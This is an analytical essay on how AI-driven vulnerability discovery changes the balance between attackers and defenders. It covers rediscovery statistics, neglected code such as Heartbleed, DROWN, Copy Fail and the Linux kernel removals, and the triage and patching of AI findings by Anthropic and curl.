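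Rediscovery, or bug collision, happens when two parties independently find the same vulnerability. Researchers studied it mainly because governments were deciding whether to keep zero-days for their own operations or report them to the software's makers. In the overlap model, the share of attackers' flaws that defenders rediscover and fix is *d*.

Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. Over the whole period, other people found and published about 40% of the underlying flaws. For a stockpile whose owner regularly removes published flaws, the median share that others found and published was 5.76% in a year and 0.87% in 90 days. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

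Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maintainers. They used records of high and critical flaws from four open-source projects, adding medium-severity flaws for OpenSSL:

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws reported by at least two parties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
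| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Second reports of the same flaw usually came quickly. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had been reported again after one month and 10.2% after a year. In Android, the figures were 13.9% and 21.9%. The OpenSSL rate is unreliable because the project kept poor records of duplicates. For example, its records list only one finder of Heartbleed, although two groups found the flaw within days of each other.

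These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the original version's figure of 15 to 20%. Herr and colleagues later found that some of the Chrome duplicates were flaws that Google's automatic testing system had found twice or that one person had reported twice.

The RAND rate is lower partly because the two studies covered different flaws and different searchers. The private group collected flaws that were useful for operations. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different methods. The people in Herr and colleagues' data reported to the same maintainers, sometimes used the same tools and could follow each other's work. For example, when well-known researchers publish several flaws in one program, others learn to look there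 too. Different people may also find the same flaw more often when it is less severe. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next tier.

The difference in observation time has the opposite effect. Ablon and Bogart could follow an exploit for years, but Herr and colleagues could normally detect a second discovery only until the patch came out, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. Herr and colleagues' rates are therefore probably too low.

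The estimated rate also depends on the choice of statistic. Ablon and Bogart calculated the life expectancy of 6.9 years by assuming that the risk of discovery stays constant. At that risk, about 13% of exploits would become public each year, more than twice their median of 5.76%. The two calculations use different subsets of the exploits, so they need not agree exactly. Still, the RAND data are compatible with a rate near the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found.

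The RAND data have other weaknesses. In a blog post, Hanno Böck objects that companies may share such data only when the results suit them, and that the report never discusses this conflict of interest. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry about adversaries who find the same flaws and keep them secret. Herr and colleagues could not observe those adversaries either.

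The RAND study more closely matches a contest between attackers and defenders, because it compares a private stock of exploits with what the public later found. If the public found between 6% and 13% of that stock each year, attackers kept most of it through any given year. So before AI, both sides were probably near the top of the overlap model's table, where more searching by both helps attackers.

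### Duplicates among AI findings

The evidence for AI searches is rougher. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the suspected flaws its models have found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates in the ledger on 8 September 2026 and about 1,650 on 2 November, or 4.4% of the 37,966 findings. VulnCheck attributes the rise to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

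The jump from two to 1,650 in eight weeks probably also reflects a change in record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches. Some duplicates could be repeat reports from Anthropic's own models. But 4.4% may be too low, because a finding is marked as a duplicate only after somebody compares it with other reports. The 4.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often two AI searches find the same flaw.

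Separate searchers do sometimes find the same flaw. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found several flaws that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them. In OpenSSL, AISLE had found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. In the experiment where five Chinese models searched the same eleven programs, four of the models made 18 discoveries between them, but all five together found only 13 distinct bugs, so at least five of the discoveries were repeats. That is a high rate of overlap, but the models started from the same inputs, which may partly explain it.

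In all these cases, people or companies searched for flaws to fix or study them. Big Sleep did find a flaw in SQLite that attackers already knew about, but Google had seen signs of a planned attack beforehand, so that search wasn't independent.

### From sparse to dense sampling

Chauvin uses "sparse" and "dense" to describe the search rather than the flaws. When people search, each side examines a small part of the available code, so they seldom find the same flaws and attackers can keep using most of theirs. Fuzzing did not change this much, because people had to write the harnesses. AI is much easier to apply to many programs, so Chauvin argues that it moves both sides towards dense sampling, where each side finds most of the flaws and so both find mostly the same ones. If defenders eventually found every flaw, attackers would have no zero-days left.

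The overlap model supports the long-run argument, but its results depend heavily on who has the tool. If defenders find and fix 75% of 1,000 flaws, the middle of Chauvin's range for Mythos Preview, and attackers still find only 5%, attackers have 12.5 usable flaws. If attackers also find 75%, they have 187.5, about four times as many as when both sides found 5%. Chauvin expects two sides using the same model on the same code to find many of the same flaws, which would lower that number. With a correlation as strong as in the example of easy and hard flaws, attackers would still have about 68. Giving defenders a head start could therefore matter more than the overlap between the tools.

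The head start helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. VulnCheck found that Anthropic's ledger marked just 217 findings as fixed in November. This is an undercount, since VulnCheck traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, but *d* is clearly much smaller than the share of flaws that AI has found. Slow patching is also the main reason Chauvin expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027.

New code is a problem for the argument because it keeps adding flaws. Suppose maintainers have fixed 990 of 1,000 old flaws, and each year's changes add 100 new ones. If an AI search before each release catches 80% of those, 20 still reach users every year, twice as many as remain in the old code. Chauvin expects searches before release to make new code largely free of vulnerabilities. These searches have a great advantage over later ones because a flaw caught before release leaves no old version for attackers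 to exploit. But maintainers would have to search every change, and OSS-Fuzz currently runs only a small part of recently changed code in most languages.

For private code, the balance depends on whether the owner searches it for flaws. A company that keeps its source code secret can let an AI system read it, while an attacker may have only the finished program, which is harder to read. Secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might have reported flaws. In the RAND data, exploits for open-source programs had a life expectancy of 6.5 years and those for closed-source programs 6.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI could increase the advantage of owners who search their own code. But Murphy and Stone note that many organisations depend on software they wrote themselves and spend little on securing it. If the owner never searches, *d* is close to zero, and attackers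 can use almost every flaw they find.

Finally, attackers can deliberately search where defenders do not. Chauvin says they already concentrate on code that fuzzers don't reach, and OSS-Fuzz publishes coverage reports that help them identify it. Attackers who use the same AI model as defenders can still choose different programs or files. Anthropic's search, for example, starts with the files its model rates highest, so an attacker could start with the others. The two sides may also find different flaws by chance. Nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed, as in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, so a defender who makes only a few runs may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with the same model.

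## Why rarely used features and protocol extensions are exposed

If attackers gain by searching where defenders do not, rarely used features are a good place to look. Software makers ship them on millions of machines, and outsiders can often trigger them, but few people test or maintain them. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the code for an optional extension to the standard that protects most web traffic.

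### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library of ready-made code that many web servers use for Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard behind encrypted web pages. In February 2012, internet engineers proposed an optional addition to TLS called the heartbeat extension. One computer sends the other a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. This confirms that the connection still works and keeps it open, so the computers don't need to negotiate a new one.

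Most websites had little use for the heartbeat extension. Web traffic usually ran over TCP, a protocol that can already check whether a connection is alive. The heartbeat was more useful for a variant of TLS that works without TCP. When the flaw became public, some large sites dealt with it by turning the extension off. But OpenSSL came with heartbeats switched on, and to remove them, a site owner had to know they existed and rebuild the library with a special option.

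Robin Seggelmann, who had helped design the extension as a doctoral student, also wrote the OpenSSL code for it. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, overlooked the mistake when he reviewed the code, and added the code to the library on 31 December 2011. The first version to contain it came out on 14 March 2012.

The mistake was a missing length check, as in MongoBleed. When someone sent a short heartbeat message with a large stated length, the server returned up to 64 kibibytes of its recent memory. The sender couldn't choose what came back, but it might include passwords or the server's private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the site.

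Nobody reported the flaw for two years, and then two groups found it independently within weeks of each other. Google's engineers had a patch by 21 March 2014 and told OpenSSL on 1 April. The Finnish security company Codenomicon dates its discovery to 3 April. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw and released the patch on 7 April, when about half a million secure web servers, 17% of those with certificates from trusted authorities, were vulnerable. It is still unclear whether attackers had found the flaw before then. Some server logs seemed to show attacks five months before the disclosure, but a harmless scanning program could have left the same traces.

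Attackers certainly used Heartbleed after it was disclosed. On 8 April 2014, someone used it to take 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency over a six-hour period. It also led to a breach of 4.5 million patient records at an American hospital chain. Some owners did not install the patch, so more than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable in June 2014, and about 91,000 devices were still vulnerable in July 2019.

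OpenSSL had little money for such important software, receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Henson was the only person who worked on it full time, for around $20,000 a year, and approved well over half of all changes to its more than 450,000 lines of code. A foundation earned extra money for the project through consulting, but clients mostly paid for new features, not for maintenance of old ones. The project was therefore likely to keep accumulating code that nobody had time to maintain.

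### How a flaw survives in code that nobody watches

Software makers leave rarely used features switched on because doing so has almost no downside for them. Switching a feature off may bring complaints from the few people who use it, while people who don't need it rarely know it is there.

More users would probably not have revealed the heartbeat flaw sooner, because it appeared only when a message stated a false length, and normal software never sends such a message. Popularity helps less directly, by attracting developers who read and change a feature's code and companies that pay for tests. Without them, nobody may write a fuzzing harness for the feature, as happened with much of GStreamer.

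An attacker can exploit a feature that few people use, as long as the target machine will run it on request. The Linux kernel, the core program of most servers and of Android phones, normally loads the code for any network protocol as soon as a program requests it, according to Ubuntu's *Kernel protections*. A machine may go for years without using a rare protocol, then load its code when an intruder's program requests it. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, therefore keeps a list of rare protocols that it will not load automatically.

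Some neglected code is much harder to reach. A driver for a network card normally runs only if the machine contains that card, so a flaw in a driver for a 1990s card threatens few people. A count of flaws in old code can therefore greatly overstate the danger unless it separates out the code that attackers can't trigger.

### Obsolete modes: DROWN

A feature can also become neglected when something better replaces it. SSL version 2, a 1990s forerunner of TLS, was long obsolete by March 2016, but many servers still accepted it. That month, researchers published DROWN, an attack that uses a server's support for SSL version 2 to decrypt modern TLS connections. They estimated that 33% of all encrypted websites were vulnerable. Each attempt at the general form of the attack cost about $400 in rented computing. Mistakes in OpenSSL's implementation of SSL version 2 made a much cheaper form possible.

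Visitors to these sites were using up-to-date encryption and had no reason to suspect a problem. A site could be exposed even if its web server was set up correctly, because the attack worked if any other server, such as one for email, used the same key and accepted the old protocol. Some owners thought they had turned the old protocol off, but until 2016 OpenSSL kept accepting SSL version 2 encryption methods that they had disabled.

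Heartbleed was a programming mistake, fixed by adding one comparison. The general DROWN attack exploited the design of SSL version 2 and its combination with the newer protocol, so better code would not have prevented it. The only reliable defence was to disable SSL version 2 on every server that shared the key.

### How much a small amount of neglected code matters

The overlap formula from the previous section gives a sense of scale. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, of which 950 are in well-watched code and 50 in neglected code. Defenders fix 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and attackers find 80% of each. The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on their exact values:

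| Code | Flaws | Attackers find | Defenders fix | Still usable by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well watched | 950 | 760 | 90% | 76 |
| Neglected | 50 | 40 | 10% | 36 |
| Both | 1,000 | 800 | 86% | 112 |

The neglected code contains 5% of the flaws but about a third of those that attackers can use. If defenders improve only in well-watched code, where they are already strong, and fix 99% of the flaws there, about 8 usable flaws remain in it. The 36 in neglected code then make up more than four fifths of all usable flaws.

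In this example, attackers find the same share of flaws in both groups, so fixing 40 more takes 32 away from them whichever group defenders search next. The groups differ in how hard the remaining flaws are to find. Repeated searches have missed the 95 unfixed flaws in well-watched code. In neglected code, 45 of the 50 flaws remain, and many of them may be easy to find.

The effect is smaller if attackers also neglect this code. If they find only 20% of the flaws there, they have 9 usable ones instead of 36. But attackers have good reason to search code that fuzzers don't test, and in 2026 several serious flaws were found in parts of Linux that most machines never use.

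### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

AF_ALG is an interface that lets ordinary programs use the Linux kernel's encryption code. Developers added it in 2010 so that programs could use special encryption hardware. Few machines have hardware worth using in this way, and most programs encrypt data with libraries such as OpenSSL instead. Biggers (2026), a kernel developer, proposed marking the interface as deprecated and wrote that most kernel developers now considered it a mistake. The proposal listed 17 CVE entries, going back to 2011, as examples of vulnerabilities in the interface.

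The flaw that prompted the proposal was Copy Fail, which lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. It entered the kernel in 2017 and affected most versions of Linux, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Xint, the security company that found it, says its researcher Taeyang Lee first suspected that a certain way of passing data into the kernel's encryption code might hide a class of flaws. The company's AI tool then searched all of that code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found.

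Xint had kept the flaw secret for a month while the makers of Linux versions prepared patches. Working exploit code was public by 29 April 2026. On 1 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Vulnerability Affecting Linux*, 2026). People who could not patch immediately could turn off the affected part of AF_ALG, which Xint said would break "nothing measurable" on most systems. Biggers later wrote that many Linux users had to disable AF_ALG in an emergency, found that nothing broke, and could have disabled it from the start.

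Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws, followed about a week later. One is in the code for ESP, part of the IPsec system for encrypting network traffic, and the other is in RxRPC, a protocol used by a file system called AFS. Like Copy Fail, Dirty Frag gives full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim told the kernel's maintainers about both flaws on 29 and 30 April. The RxRPC flaw still had no patch when the flaws and a demonstration exploit became public. Microsoft's *Active attack* (2026) reported limited exploitation. Neither source says that Kim used AI, so only Copy Fail is a clear case of attackers exploiting a flaw in a little-used interface after someone found the flaw with AI.

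Böck (2026), in *Recent Kernel exploits, attack surface reduction, example IPSEC*, asked why so many computers expose this code when few of them use IPsec. The AF_ALG interface shows one reason. Biggers explains that only a handful of programs use it, among them iwd, which manages Wi-Fi connections, and one that encrypts disks. But the kernel's developers have a rule against changes that break existing programs, so these few programs keep the interface on almost every Linux machine. The programs could switch to an ordinary encryption library, but their developers have little incentive to do the work because mostly other people deal with the interface's flaws.

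AF_ALG had also been tested. Biggers names syzbot, an automatic system that fuzzes the kernel, as one of the tools that kept finding flaws in it. By Biggers' rough count, the interface had at least four flaws in a year that let users take control of a machine. Years of testing and patching had evidently not made it safe, which is a strong argument for removing it.

### Linux deletes old code

In the same weeks, Linux developers were deleting code on a large scale. Torvalds, in *Pull networking deletions from Jakub Kicinski*, accepted the removal of several old parts of the kernel's networking code in April. They included:

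- support for ISDN, a type of digital telephone line
- the AX.25 protocol and related code, with which amateur radio operators exchange data
- many of the protocols and drivers for ATM, an older network technology used on some broadband lines
- drivers for network cards from the 1990s

Slashdot's *Linux Drops ISDN Subsystem and Other Old Network Drivers* (2026) puts the total at 138,161 lines, about a third of one per cent of the kernel's 40 million.

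Kicinski, who helps to maintain the networking code, explained the removals in the request that Torvalds accepted. The old code had long been a burden, because syzbot kept finding bugs in it and beginners kept trying to fix them. Kicinski argued that to survive the "LLM-pocalypse", "this code needs to find a dedicated owner or get deleted". Maintainers had discussed the removals several times before, and each time someone had wanted to keep the code but had not offered to look after it. According to the separate notice for amateur radio, which Høiland-Jørgensen (2026) quoted and approved, nobody had helped with the AI-generated bug reports, so the code had to go "to protect our sanity".

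The next version of Linux also removed AppleTalk, a networking system that Apple introduced in 1985 and dropped in 2009. Privacy Guides' *Linux Removes Support for Legacy AppleTalk Protocol in Response to AI Patches* quotes Kicinski as saying that AppleTalk had recently received a burst of AI-generated fixes "which nobody is reviewing". Kicinski's *Networking for 7.2* (2026) included the removal in June and also removed more ATM code and some features with no known users.

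Some people still used the deleted code. When a change elsewhere in the kernel made the amateur radio code crash in 2025, Pidoux (2025), the founding president of the French amateur satellite society, objected to talk of removing it. Pidoux wrote that many amateurs were still experimenting with AX.25 and that small university satellites worldwide relied on it for their data and commands. But most of these users may not need it inside the kernel, because most current AX.25 software runs as an ordinary program, according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *Linux Kernel Drops AX.25 and Amateur Radio Subsystem Support* (2026).

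Another objection was that users had too little time to speak up. The developer Daniel Palmer raised this about the network card drivers the day after Kicinski sent the request. Kicinski replied that waiting longer for mailing list replies achieves little, because real users turn up a few releases later, when they notice that something is missing. In the past, such users had emailed the maintainers, who then restored the driver. Torvalds agreed that individual drivers could easily return if anyone used them, but could not imagine anyone using one of these cards, the 3c509, outside a museum. That driver returned within a month because somebody had offered to maintain it.

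Kicinski kept one ATM driver after David Woodhouse, who had worked on it, objected that OpenWrt, a version of Linux for home routers, would have to drop support for some devices. Woodhouse admitted that he didn't care enough to find a broadband line to test it on, and Kicinski warned that "if one 'fix' arrives for this driver - it's going".

### The rise in kernel CVEs

These deletions were a response to a large increase in the number of known flaws. For years, each new version of the kernel fixed about 500 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. A sharp rise first became clear in 2026, with Linux 7.0. Reporters read different figures from a graph of the rise by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer. TechSpot (2026) gives about 1,000 for version 7.0 and over 1,500 for 7.2, while Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives roughly 1,200 and nearly 2,000. TechSpot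 says that AI tools found most of the recent vulnerabilities.

The danger has probably grown much less than these numbers. Most of the flaws are minor or are in obsolete drivers and features, according to TechSpot, and Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quotes a similar assessment. Many would matter only on a machine with unusual hardware. The rise also includes flaws that developers have fixed, most of which were already in the kernel before anyone found them. Still, the age of code is a poor guide to its danger if attackers can reach it. Copy Fail was also in an obscure part of the kernel, and it affected nearly everyone.

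Sources disagree on how many of the AI-generated reports were false. Privacy Guides presents the deletions as a way to cope with bogus reports and patches from amateurs whose AI tools invent bugs. Kroah-Hartman says in *LLMs and the kernel security process* that even the "best" models are wrong a quarter of the time, which would make most of their output correct. The disagreement may come partly from who was using the tools and which models they chose. Kicinski's removal request also cites a colleague's estimate, which Kicinski thought about right, that they spend about 40% of their time checking AI output, whether correct or not.

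The share of false reports may not have mattered much for the deleted code. Even a correct report about an ISDN driver takes up a maintainer's time, and the maintainer may have no ISDN line to test the fix on. Nobody has published a count of the false reports about this code, so it is unclear whether better AI tools would have saved it.

### Does cheap attention favour defenders here?

AI could help defenders most in neglected code. Flaws survived there because nobody had time to read the code, and an AI system can read it cheaply. Xint's search of the kernel's encryption code took an hour. Kroah-Hartman describes someone who spent $10,000 and three days searching 200 targets and got 108 verified critical findings, at less than $100 each. In the example of the 1,000 flaws, raising the share that defenders fix in neglected code from 10% to 90% would cut the number of flaws available to attackers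 there from 36 to 4. A similar gain in well-watched code would require finding flaws that everyone has missed.

Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it. By the end, people were sending in AI-generated fixes for AppleTalk, but no maintainer was reviewing them, and an unreviewed fix can break the feature or add a new flaw. An attacker who searches the same code can use any flaws they find without waiting for anyone to review their work.

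AI may also be worse at fixing old code than at finding flaws in it. In April, Kicinski wondered whether a model that had just found a flaw could also write the patch. Gushchin (2026), who develops Sashiko, an AI system that reviews changes to the kernel, guessed that this would work for fewer than half of the issues, but warned that the guess could be "wildly off". Sashiko often finds old flaws while checking new code. Gushchin planned to collect these in a database for maintainers but worried that many would stay there forever. Models have improved since April, so the share they can patch may be higher now, but somebody still has to decide whether a patch is right.

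The kernel's record partly supports both sides. The CVE figures count flaws that developers have fixed, many of them in old and obscure drivers, so cheap AI searches clearly lead to repairs in neglected code. Developers deleted the parts for which no one was willing to handle the reports. The number of people willing to maintain a piece of code therefore seems a better guide to who gains from AI than how little attention the code received in the past. AI can help even one maintainer fix years of accumulated flaws, but if the code has no maintainer, AI mainly helps attackers unless the defenders find a way to do without the code.

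### Deletion, switching off, isolation and adoption

There are four main ways to deal with a neglected feature:

| Remedy | Effect on its flaws | Main drawback | Example in Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | All disappear from new versions, including those nobody has found | Remaining users lose the feature, and old versions keep the flaws | ISDN, AppleTalk |
| Leave it off by default | They remain, but most machines no longer expose them | Whoever turns it on gets all the flaws | Ubuntu's list of rare protocols |
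| Isolate it | They remain, but exploiting one gives an attacker less | Someone has to rewrite or move the code | AX.25 as an ordinary program |
| Find a new maintainer | Somebody fixes them one by one | Depends on that person's time and skill | The 3c509 driver |

**Deletion** is the only one of the four that permanently removes undiscovered flaws. For example, in 2025 Linux developers removed one function of AF_ALG from version 6.1 of the kernel, apparently by accident. The public Copy Fail exploit depended on that function, so it failed on version 6.1, though it worked on others.

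But many machines will run older kernels for years. In May 2026, Pidoux offered five fixes for the amateur radio code, tested on real equipment, and asked the maintainers to include them in the kernel versions that still had the code. Kicinski suggested sending them to the separate repository where the maintainers had moved the deleted code. Kicinski thought the code there had only been compile-tested. People who need a deleted feature may therefore end up with a less well-tested version of it than before.

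**Switching a feature off** helps sooner because owners can do it on the version they already have. After Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and a third flaw appeared within two weeks, a developer released ModuleJail, a script that blocks every kernel component the machine is not currently using. Linuxiac's *ModuleJail Blocks Unused Linux Kernel Modules to Limit Attack Surface* also mentions a proposed "Killswitch" for the kernel. Such a script can block a component the owner needs only once a month, so it suits a server with a fixed job better than a laptop. The off setting must also work, and in OpenSSL it did not always work before DROWN.

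A milder version restricts a feature to trusted users. Lutomirski (2026) proposed that AF_ALG require administrator rights by default, with a setting to override this. Copy Fail would have been nearly useless against a machine with this rule, since anyone allowed to use the interface would already have had full control. Linux 7.2 deprecated AF_ALG but still includes it, according to OSTechNix's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Deprecates AF_ALG*.

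Amateur radio developers favour **isolation**, which means running the protocol code outside the kernel. In an exchange with Hemminger (2026), Dan Cross wrote that they were close to agreeing on such an implementation. Popular programs already handle two of the three main protocols this way, and the links are so slow that the loss of speed hardly matters. A flaw in such a program would normally give an attacker only that program's rights, not control of the whole machine.

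Heartbleed shows the limits of moving code out of the kernel. OpenSSL already ran outside it, but the secrets were in the same program as the flaw, so an attacker needed nothing else to read them. Kamran (2026) defended AF_ALG because it lets a program use an encryption key without keeping the key in its own memory, which would protect the key from a flaw like Heartbleed. Biggers answers, more convincingly on the evidence of 2026, that a separate ordinary program can hold the key just as well, and that the benefit means little when the interface itself has a serious flaw every few months.

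**Adoption** is the best choice when people depend on a feature, because it keeps the feature for everyone. Support for NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless payments, faced removal in April but was kept because someone volunteered to help with it. Lunn (2026), another networking developer, suggested that anyone restoring an old driver should also add their name to the kernel's list of maintainers. Lunn guessed that the remaining users of such drivers were enthusiasts who could judge whether a bug report from an AI system was worth acting on.

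Soon after Heartbleed, thirteen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for important open-source projects, and the fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. But AISLE's later discoveries in OpenSSL show that well-maintained code can still have flaws that only a better search will find.

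## Checking and reporting what AI finds

Before maintainers can fix a flaw that an AI system has found, somebody has to check that it is real and report it to them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that progress in software security used to be limited by finding flaws, and is now limited by checking, reporting and patching them. Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of this work. The developers of curl, a data transfer program with over twenty billion installations, have described what it is like to receive these reports.

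### Triage step by step

A finding normally goes through five steps:

1. **Reproduce it.** Someone runs the software with the proof of concept and watches for the failure. AI systems now do much of this. According to Daniel Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, a collection of blog posts by curl's lead developer, making a working demonstration used to be a hard part of a reporter's job, but "now it's just a prompt or two".
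2. **Judge whether an attacker can reach it and how much harm it could do.** A crash may be harmless if only the program's owner can cause it. This step requires knowing what the program promises its users and how people run it. AI systems are still poor at it.
3. **Check for duplicates.** The flaw may already have a fix, or someone else may have reported it. Many reports are private, so often only the maintainers can tell.
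4. **Report it.** The maintainers need a short explanation, the affected versions and, ideally, a suggested patch. AI systems can write all of this, but Stenberg complains that their reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves.
5. **Agree a date.** The finder and the maintainers decide when to publish the details. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also promises to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending one project a large number of findings.

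Maintainers usually repeat the first three steps themselves. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that curl's security team had seven members and that assessing a report took several of them from hours to days. Better reports take longer to assess, according to slides by Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, presumably because nobody can dismiss them quickly. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

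The second step can take a lot of judgement, as one serious flaw shows. On 15 September 2026, curl's maintainers received a report from Anthropic of a flaw in uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the protocol that carries web pages, and confirmed it within hours. An attacker could in theory use the flaw to run code on a victim's machine, but only if the victim uploaded a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server and the machine's memory had a particular layout, which differs between versions of Linux. The maintainers thought a crash was much more likely, so they rated the flaw high instead of critical. They released the fix on 14 October, two weeks earlier than planned.

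### From candidate finding to patch

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Six outside security firms check findings for the company, starting with those that look most severe. On 2 November 2026, the figures were:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 | |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
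| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those checked |
| Confirmed, then reported to maintainers | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without an outside check | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

By far the largest drop comes at the first step, where the firms had not checked 31,590 candidates, or 83% of the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produced, so an unchecked one may or may not be a real flaw. There is no good reason to assume that 94.2% of them are real, which would add nearly 30,000 flaws, because the firms concentrated on the findings that looked most severe and the rest may include many more harmless bugs. The 94.2% also includes flaws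 that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

The firms rejected only 367 findings. Another 4,147 were confirmed but not reported. Some of these were duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many of the others.

The last drop-off is between reporting a flaw and patching it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share of reports with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. In an average week over those five months, the models added about 640 candidates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports, and maintainers patched about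 23 of the reported flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers had to respond, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the work of maintainers who were already overworked. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down to give them time to design patches. The 90-day deadline explains less of the shortfall in November, since every flaw reported in May had passed it by then.

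### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

VulnCheck considers these results a failure because only 217 findings are marked as fixed in the ledger, the detailed list behind the dashboard. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% confirmation rate, because Anthropic had withdrawn 419 findings and marked many others as duplicates.

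*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German AI website KIberblick, compares the criticism with the dashboard. The 217 findings are those marked "fixed" in the ledger, a narrower category than the 629 for which Anthropic knows of a patch. The confirmation rate covers only the findings that outside firms checked, so withdrawals elsewhere in the ledger need not lower it. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that matches another of its own findings, so the duplicates are not evidence that outsiders found the same flaws, though VulnCheck interprets them as flaws that other people found first.

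VulnCheck is still right about the main problem, because even 629 patches are few for 5,087 reports. But both figures leave out a large part of Project Glasswing. About 50 partners used Mythos Preview on their own software, and Anthropic says they found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in the first month. If a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco fixes a flaw it found in its own product, neither figure includes the fix. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of these flaws the partners have fixed.

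Companies probably fix their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, more than twenty times the number of patches open-source maintainers had made by 22 May. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix.

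All three parties have something to sell or promote. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Claude Security now uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' code, according to SecurityWeek. KIberblick runs its own small AI search, which has reported 120 findings to 15 projects. Cornelißen says 80% of these now have fixes and credits careful checking before each report. The low number of reports, an average of eight per project, may also have helped, because maintainers can deal with eight more easily than with hundreds.

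### What the reports mean for curl

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week, and most did not describe a real security problem. Some described problems that AI had made up. One report in Stenberg's slides cited a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. From February 2026, curl no longer paid rewards for reports, partly because maintainers were worn out by saying "This isn't real" many times a day.

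The false reports have since almost disappeared. Stenberg says this happened in spring 2026, and that curl then received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some AI help and most of them accurate. Ending the rewards may have helped, but better models probably mattered too, because the number of reports rose again without payment. The maintainers now have more work than when the reports were bad, because they have to investigate most of them.

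Anthropic's best model, Mythos, at first added little. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report from May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but added that AI tools in general were much better than older code analysers. Four months later, Anthropic used its new scanning service and reported the serious HTTP/2 flaw, which Stenberg called one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. That is a good reason not to generalise from the May report.

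To cope with the workload, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, which gave them time to rest, review other people's changes and work on neglected parts of the code. Stenberg knew of no harm to users, but wrote at the end of the month that it was too early to be sure. People may have held their reports until August.

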